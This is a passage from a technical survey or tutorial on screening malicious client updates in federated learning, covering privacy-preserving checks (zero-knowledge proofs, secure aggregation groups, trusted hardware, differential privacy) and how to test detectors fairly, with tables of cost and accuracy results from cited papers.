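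The proofs require a lot of computation and communication. For a model with 262,000 parameters, a client needed 154 seconds to prove that all of them were within a limit, or 477 seconds on a weaker machine. It sent 51 MB, 48 times as much as without protection. The table shows the computation time per round with 48 clients.

| Task and number of parameters | Secure aggregation only | All parameters checked | Random sample checked |
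|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 19,000 | 2 s | 122 s | 20 s |
| CIFAR-10, 62,000 | 2 s | 251 s | 38 s |
| CIFAR-10, 273,000 | 21 s | 2,216 s (extrapolated) | 131 s |
| Shakespeare text, 818,000 | 881 s | 5,386 s (extrapolated) | 1,114 s |

The server chooses the sample after the clients have committed to their values, so an attacker cannot know which parameters to keep within the limit. If a harmful update breaks the limit in at least 0.5% of its parameters, as the settings assume, checking about 3,700 of them misses it only once in 100 million times. But if an attacker breaks the limit in only ten of 262,000 parameters, a sample of that size catches the update about 13% of the time.

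*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) supports a much wider range of checks. Each client splits its update, and a proof that the update passes the check, into shares and sends one share of each to every other client. The other clients verify the proof together, and the malicious ones cannot reconstruct the update from their shares. This works if fewer than a third of the clients are malicious. The checks tested include the update's length, its distance from a reference update trained on public data, and its cosine similarity to the previous global update.

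With 100 clients, a round took 2.4 seconds and 13 MB per client for updates of 1,000 numbers, and 20.5 seconds and 132 MB per client for updates of 10,000. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used random projection to shorten CIFAR-10 updates from 273,000 parameters to 10,000, and accuracy fell by about 7%. Both time and data grow in proportion to the length of the update, so checking all 273,000 parameters would take about nine minutes and 3.6 GB per client in every round.

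In principle, the check could be an autoencoder with published weights, though only simpler rules were tested. The check has to be public so that clients can prove their updates pass it. An attacker can therefore run the check on an update before sending it, and keep adjusting the update until it passes.

Each proof also covers only one update, so it cannot replace methods that compare clients, such as Krum or clustering. An earlier system, BREA, runs MultiKrum on hidden updates, but it reveals the distance between every pair of clients' updates. These distances could show which clients have similar data. EIFFeL was also 18.5 times faster than BREA with 250 clients and updates of 1,000 numbers, taking 10.4 seconds per round.

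### Using two servers or trusted hardware

Comparing clients is easier with two servers. Client A could split its change of 2 into random shares of 61 and 41, which add up to 2 modulo 100, and send one to each server. Neither share alone reveals anything about the change, but the servers can jointly calculate distances between updates and exclude outliers. The clients must trust the two operators not to combine their shares.

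This approach can avoid the most resource-intensive cryptography, but it is hard to arrange. According to Lycklama and colleagues, organisations have struggled to deploy it even when an external non-profit ran one of the servers. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues note that existing two-server systems for distance-based screening assume that both servers follow the protocol.

Another option is to run the detector inside *trusted hardware*, a processor with a protected area that the server's operator cannot read. The processor can also prove to clients which program it is running (remote attestation). Bonawitz and colleagues suggest such hardware only for the initial exchange of keys, but a server could also use it to decrypt and score updates. Any detector that works on ordinary updates would then work unchanged. At four bytes per parameter, 100 updates from the 199,210-parameter digit network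 take up about 80 MB, so memory should not be a serious obstacle for small models. However, clients have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody can extract secrets from the processor indirectly, for instance by timing its operations.

### Scoring sums over groups

A server can also run secure aggregation separately within small groups and score each group's sum. As with bucketing, this weakens the signal. In a sum of 16 updates, one attacker's shift stays the same size, but the standard deviation of honest variation grows fourfold if the updates are independent. A shift of eight standard deviations in an individual update is therefore only two in the sum. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the server would almost always flag the individual update but would flag the group only about 16% of the time.

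Reshuffling the groups each round and averaging the scores of the groups containing the attacker over 16 rounds restores the original signal, provided the attacker repeats the shift and honest variation is independent between rounds.

The server still can't tell which member of a flagged group is the attacker, and excluding the whole group also removes its honest clients. If ten attackers are spread at random over ten groups of 16, about two thirds of the groups contain at least one attacker. Excluding those groups would discard about 64% of the honest clients.

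Overlapping groups can narrow down the suspects. For example, the server could arrange 16 clients in a four-by-four grid and obtain the sum of the updates in each row and column. If only the second row and the third column look abnormal, the client where they cross is the likely attacker. Groups of four weaken the signal by a factor of only two. But two attackers in different rows and columns produce four suspects, two of them honest.

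*FedGT* (2023) uses overlapping groups and a decoding step to infer which clients are malicious. Smaller groups make this easier but hide each client's update less well. Overlaps can also expose an update. If the server knows the sum of the updates from clients A, B and C and the sum from A and B, it can subtract to get C's update. In tests on digits, photographs and skin images, *FedGT* significantly outperformed Pillutla and colleagues' private geometric median.

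*SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides 1,000 clients into 27 random groups of about 37. Neither the clients nor the server can choose who joins which group, so attackers cannot fill a group to expose its one honest member. The server sees only the leading digits of each group's combined model. If the groups' distances from the global model vary unusually widely, the server excludes the farthest groups. Masking within groups requires less computation than masking across all 1,000 clients.

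In most tests of attacks late in training, this method detected the attack every time and flagged no groups made up entirely of honest clients. These attackers had to scale up their updates considerably, so their shifts remained visible in the sums. The reported false positive rate of 0% is calculated over groups instead of clients, so excluding five groups with one attacker each removes about 180 honest clients, or 18% of them, without adding a false positive. When there were more attackers than groups, the server excluded most of the groups and training stalled.

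### Noise added by the server

*Differential privacy* limits how much anyone can learn about the data from a result by adding random noise. A randomised procedure $\mathcal A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and any set of results $S$,

$$\Pr[\mathcal A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal A(D')\in S].$$

Neighbouring datasets may differ in one example or in all of one client's data, depending on what the system protects. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the probabilities can differ by at most about 11%, whereas with $\varepsilon=5$ one can be up to about 148 times the other.

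If the server adds noise after combining the updates, it can still screen the original updates first. The noise then protects clients from people who see the resulting model, but not from the server. If secure aggregation also hides the updates from the server, the server can use proofs such as RoFL's to enforce the limit on each update's length, which determines how much noise is needed.

However, screening can undermine the privacy guarantee. If every update has a length of at most $M$, removing one client normally changes the sum by at most $M$, and the server sets the noise to hide a change of that size. But if the server excludes every client with an above-average error, removing one client can also change which others are included. A client with a huge error is excluded, but it may raise the average enough to keep three others below it. Without that client, the server would exclude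 those three, and the sum could change by up to $3M$. The noise would then be too small for the promised level of privacy.

### Noise added by clients

If clients add noise before sending their updates, the server never receives the originals, but the total noise must be much greater than if the server added it. If each of 100 clients adds as much noise as the server would have added once, the sum contains ten times as much. Lycklama and colleagues consider the resulting loss of accuracy impractical in many situations.

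Strong privacy of this kind also limits every possible detector. Suppose the guarantee covers a client's entire dataset, and an attacker poisons its data but adds the required noise. Let $S$ be the set of updates the detector flags, $r$ the share of attackers it catches and $f$ the share of honest clients it flags. The definition then gives

$$r\le e^{\varepsilon}f .$$

With a false positive rate of 5%, a detector can catch at most 5.5% of these attackers from a single update at $\varepsilon=0.1$, or 13.6% at $\varepsilon=1$. At $\varepsilon=5$, the limit is above 99%. Repeated updates make detection easier because the privacy loss adds up. After 20 rounds at $\varepsilon=0.1$ each, the limit rises to about 37%.

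The limit is also looser if the guarantee covers only single examples and the attacker poisons many. It does not apply to attackers who do not add the noise, but their updates may stand out because they are much shorter than other clients' updates.

Alonso and Alishahi (2024), in *Autoencoder for Detecting Malicious Updates in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, measured how noise affects an autoencoder. Despite the title, their autoencoder scores MNIST images instead of update vectors. They added between 500 and 5,000 subtly altered images to 10,000 clean ones. For $\varepsilon$ up to 1, they tested batches of 200 images and discarded any batch whose reconstruction accuracy fell by 0.2. For $\varepsilon$ of 5 or more, they discarded individual images whose loss was 0.03 above normal. The table averages results over the different numbers of altered images.

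| $\varepsilon$ | Altered images caught | Clean images discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 77.7% | 83.6% |
| 5 | 87.4% | 45.9% |
| 30 | 97.7% | 32.3% |

With strong privacy, the detector did worse than chance on average, since discarding 83.6% of all images at random would also catch 83.6% of the altered ones. With 1,500 altered images, it caught only 10.6% of them while discarding 84% of the clean ones. With 3,000, it caught all of them only because it discarded every image.

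Detection improved at $\varepsilon=30$, but the definition then allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about ten trillion, which is almost no privacy guarantee. Even at that setting, with 500 altered images, only about 15% of the discarded images had been altered. Alonso and Alishahi also chose the thresholds that worked best among those they tried, so the results may be optimistic. In a real federated system, the server would have no client images to score, and the experiment does not show how well an autoencoder would detect malicious updates after clients had added noise.

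## Testing a detector before relying on it

A detector's published score depends as much on the attacks, data and threshold used in the test as on the detector. An operator therefore has to test the detector again on a simulation of the system it will protect, with the same model, similar clients and the same number of clients per round.

### The order of the tests

The operator should first write down what the simulated attackers control and know, including their share of the clients and whether they can see the global model, the detector, its threshold and other clients' updates. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider access to other clients' updates impractical, because an attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might then miss the upload deadline. A test that grants this access anyway gives a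 cautious estimate of the damage.

The next run has no attackers, so every flag is a false alarm. If the true false positive rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 100 independent honest cases is $(1-f)^{100}$, which is 5% when $f$ is 2.95%. A run of 100 cases without a false alarm therefore shows only that the rate is below about 3%, at 95% confidence. At a 3% rate, the detector would flag an average of three honest clients in every round of 100. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without a false alarm. Five clients observed for 20 rounds provide fewer than 100 independent cases, because each client's data change little between rounds. Recall is also uncertain in small tests. A detector that catches all ten attackers could have a true recall of only 74%, at the same confidence level.

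The next tests use crude faults, such as all-zero models, reversed or greatly enlarged updates, random noise, recycled updates and a single corrupted coordinate. These are easy to simulate, and a detector that misses them needs fixing before anyone tests it against more sophisticated attacks.

Simulated attackers should know how the detector works and look for the most harmful update it will accept. Testing only against older attacks is not enough, because attackers can adapt to evade distance tests. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that 40% used simplistic attacks.

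The operator should repeat all these runs with different data splits, including one that leaves a whole kind of client, such as hospitals with a particular scanner, out of the data used to fit the detector. The runs should also vary the round in which the attack starts, because attackers present from the first round can corrupt the detector's history, and the detector may be out of date by the time later attackers start.

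Every run needs comparisons with plain averaging, norm clipping and a robust mean, such as the trimmed mean, because the best simple rule varies. In the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, norm clipping beat the median by about five points under untargeted attacks on MNIST, but lost to it by about three on CIFAR-10. Krum, MultiKrum and Bulyan all did worse than plain averaging on MNIST.

Another useful comparison is to exclude the same number of clients at random. If accuracy is just as good with random exclusions, the detector's choices are not helping. Each method should get the same number of tuning runs, and the final test should use attacks and random seeds that were not used for tuning.

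### What to record

The operator should report the false positive rate for each client and each round as well as the average, because the average can hide a hospital that the detector wrongly flags every time. The operator should also measure detection delay both in rounds before the first flag and in bad updates accepted during that time. For example, a phone that sends a bad update every tenth round and is first flagged the third time goes undetected for 20 rounds, but the server accepts only two of its bad updates.

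Reports of final accuracy should include separate figures for rare classes, along with the number of test images behind each figure. If the model gets 17 of 20 images of a rare class right, its true accuracy on that class could be anywhere from 62% to 97%.

For backdoors, the operator should measure how often the trigger works throughout training. Chen and colleagues found that attacks became less stable under practical conditions, so success in the final round alone is a poor measure. They recommend also reporting how much the attack's success varies over time and how much the attack reduces ordinary accuracy.

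Combining these measures into one score loses information. Zhang and colleagues rate defences against data poisoning by adding the share of normal accuracy that remains to the share of targeted attacks that fail. A perfect defence scores 2, and the best ones reached about 1.75. A defence that keeps full accuracy but lets a backdoor work 25% of the time would score 1.75, as would one that blocks the backdoor completely but loses 25% of the model's accuracy.

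### Why a backdoor can succeed despite a high F1

A detector can score well in every round and still fail to prevent a backdoor. Suppose 10 of 50 clients are planting one, and in every round the detector catches nine of them without flagging any honest client. Precision is 100%, recall is 90% and F1 is 0.95. The remaining attacker still has 1/41 of the weight in each average. If its update alone would raise the model's output for the trigger by 1, the average raises it by 0.024 per round, or 2.4 after 100 rounds if honest training does not undo the change. Without screening, the ten attackers would raise the output by 0.2 per round, so the detector makes the backdoor about eight times slower to plant.

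When a test pools different attacks, a detector can get a high F1 even if it misses one attack entirely. If 90 simulated clients reverse their updates and 10 plant a backdoor, a detector that catches all 90, misses all 10 and flags no honest clients gets an F1 of 0.95. The operator should therefore report recall separately for each attack.

### How the test itself can raise the score

Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, showed how much F1 can change without any improvement in the detector. They ran a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples, with default settings on the KDDCUP network records, and changed only how they split the data and set the threshold. The table gives averages over 100 runs. The second and fourth columns follow from the dataset's 19.7% share of anomalies.

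| Test set and threshold | Anomalies in test set | F1 | F1 from flagging everything | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all records, threshold from training data | 20% | 0.102 | 0.33 | 0.736 |
| All anomalies and 20% of normal records, threshold from the true anomaly share | 55% | 0.762 | 0.71 | 0.735 |
| All anomalies and 5% of normal records, threshold from the true anomaly share | 83% | 0.940 | 0.91 | 0.735 |
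| The same test set, threshold chosen for the best F1 | 83% | 0.971 | 0.91 | 0.737 |

A rule that flags every record would get an F1 of 0.91 on the same test set, so the detector's 0.94 is only slightly better. With the ordinary split, the detector did worse than that rule. The AUC hardly changed because it does not depend on how common anomalies are.

If a detector's threshold is based on the true share of anomalies, it flags as many items as there are anomalies. Every false alarm is matched by a missed anomaly, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. When a paper does not explain its threshold, readers can check whether these three scores match. DAGMM's original results and the FLANDERS experiments both relied on thresholds based on the true share of anomalies.

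Calculating F1 for honest clients instead of attackers can also inflate it. If 10 of 100 clients are attackers and a detector flags nobody, its F1 is 0.95 for honest clients and zero for attackers.

### The 2022 re-evaluation of twelve detectors

Alvarez, Verdier and colleagues (2022), in *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, trained each of twelve detectors on half the normal examples, then tested it on the other half plus all the anomalies. The table gives F1 scores in percent for five of the detectors. Local outlier factor compares neighbouring densities, as LoMar does, and NeuTraLAD learns to distinguish altered versions of normal examples. Arrhythmia and Thyroid are medical datasets.

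| Detector | KDDCUP | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Arrhythmia | Thyroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGMM | 95.9 | 55.8 | 50.6 | 48.6 |
| Plain autoencoder | 93.2 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 59.0 |
| Local outlier factor | 95.1 | 63.8 | 61.5 | 68.6 |
| One-class support vector machine | 96.7 | 45.4 | 63.5 | 68.1 |
| NeuTraLAD | 96.4 | 59.5 | 60.7 | 73.4 |

No detector was best on every dataset. All twelve scored between 89% and 98% on KDDCUP, so Alvarez and colleagues recommend using that dataset only as a basic check. The one-class support vector machine had the highest score on Arrhythmia, which has 452 examples and 274 features. Of the datasets, Arrhythmia comes closest to the shortage of examples that a federated server faces, but none of them contains client updates.

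Careful tuning made the older methods more competitive than earlier papers had suggested. Results for the same method also varied widely between papers. For DSEBM-r, an energy-based network that scores examples by reconstruction error, the original paper reported an F1 of 0.84 on Thyroid, the DAGMM paper reported 0.15, and Alvarez and colleagues obtained 0.24. A new detector can easily look better than an older one if its developers tune only the new one.

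The re-evaluation has its own bias, because it chose each detector's threshold to maximise F1 on the labelled test data, which can make the results misleading. For example, the detector DROCC had a recall of 99.6% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but its AUC was 0.51, barely better than guessing. Its precision was 29.6% and anomalies made up about 29% of the test set, so it was flagging almost everything.

Fourure and colleagues recommend reporting only the AUC, whereas Alvarez and colleagues prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to performance on anomalies. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the plain autoencoder's AUC was 88.2%, and its area under the precision-recall curve was 68.9%. The AUC is better for comparing tests with different shares of anomalies, but it includes thresholds that no server would use. Suppose every attacker scores higher than exactly 80% of honest clients.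 The AUC is 0.80, but the detector can't catch any attackers without also flagging a fifth of the honest clients. An operator who can tolerate false alarms for 1% of honest clients should report recall at that rate, alongside the AUC.

### Realistic numbers of attackers

About 30% of the defence papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed used only MNIST, which they describe as intrinsically robust to poisoning. They also call 20% malicious clients a common benchmark and use it themselves. Earlier work on untargeted attacks typically assumed a system of 50 to 100 clients, 20 to 50% of them malicious, with every client taking part in every round.

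Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers could realistically corrupt the data of at most about 0.1% of clients in a large phone system, and directly control the updates of at most about 0.01%. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 0.01% is 100,000 phones. At the paper's estimate of $25 per device, buying them would cost $2.5 million, while buying 25% of the billion phones would cost over $6 billion.

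They tested plain averaging at these smaller shares on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a set of shopping records.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Corrupted data, 0.1% of clients | Corrupted updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

A loss of nine or ten points from 0.01% of clients is substantial, although Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence. Their paper is also inconsistent about FEMNIST. The loss is about two points for corrupted updates and five for corrupted data in its detailed results, but ten and two elsewhere.

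A complicated detector has to outperform simple defenses such as norm clipping to be worth using. With norm clipping, MultiKrum or the trimmed mean, attacks by 1% of clients reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Without an attack, clipping did not reduce accuracy. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, plain averaging and norm clipping both reached 86.6%, while the median reached 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%.

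These results cover only untargeted attacks, and clipping protects less well against backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues also measure each attack by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, so a model that reaches 82% and then falls to 40% would appear almost unharmed. This measure is reasonable only if the server can recognise and keep the best version.

"Back to the Drawing Board" argues that direct tampering with updates is unlikely in groups of banks or hospitals, because they have contracts and professionally maintained software. It also found that data poisoning had no effect in such groups, even with plain averaging. Accidental faults can still affect a large share of a small group, since one hospital with a broken data pipeline is 10% of a group of ten. Tests with 10 to 30% abnormal clients are therefore a reasonable way to model faults in small groups, but not attacks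 on phones.

Testing a detector with a realistic share of compromised clients requires long simulations. If 0.01% of clients are compromised and 50 clients participate per round, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. It makes sense to use the realistic share to estimate the risk and a larger one to measure what the detector can catch.

### What recent benchmarks have settled

Chen and colleagues built TFLlib, a framework for testing attacks on images, text and tables under practical conditions. They conclude that idealised tests often overstate the risk of poisoning. In their tests, several attacks that had looked consistently strong became less effective or visibly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy, and results depended much more on the dataset.

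Random selection of clients explains part of the difference. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients per round, Chen and colleagues calculate that an adversary must control at least 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of placing four or more in a round. The exact number is 69 if the server cannot pick the same client twice in a round. They also put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at one in 100,000, but that is the chance that one particular client is picked in all of five particular rounds. If 20 of the 100 clients are malicious, there is a 61% chance that five consecutive rounds each include at least one of them.

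Zhang and colleagues are more pessimistic about defences than Chen and colleagues. They tested 2,040 combinations of attacks, defences and settings, and found almost no robust defence for non-IID data. The two findings are compatible because every client took part in every round of Zhang's benchmark, which gives attackers more opportunities than they would have in a large phone system. The benchmark also used only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

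None of the 17 defences in that benchmark scores updates with an autoencoder or a learned density model, so it provides no independent ranking of those detectors. *BackFed* (2025) offers standard datasets, threat models and measures for testing backdoors in image and language models, which should make future comparisons easier. Raj and colleagues still find that inconsistent datasets, data splits, attacks and measures make methods hard to compare.

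Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list include a robust aggregation rule such as Krum or Bulyan.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many exclusions in rounds without attackers | The threshold always excludes someone, or the calibration updates are too uniform | The false positive rate on new honest updates |
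| Scores follow update size | The detector uses unscaled errors | Scores against update length and the client's amount of data |
| The same honest clients get flagged every round | Their data are unusual | Accuracy on their data, and a sample of the data if they agree |
| False alarms increase during training | The detector or threshold is out of date | Honest scores by round |
| Different random seeds flag different clients | The detector's training is unstable | Agreement between several runs |
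| High F1, but the backdoor works | A few attackers get through, or easy attacks dominate the test | Recall for each attack, and backdoor success by round |
| Good results on simulated clients, poor results on real ones | The public data or simulated training differ from the clients' | Scores from a few trusted real clients |
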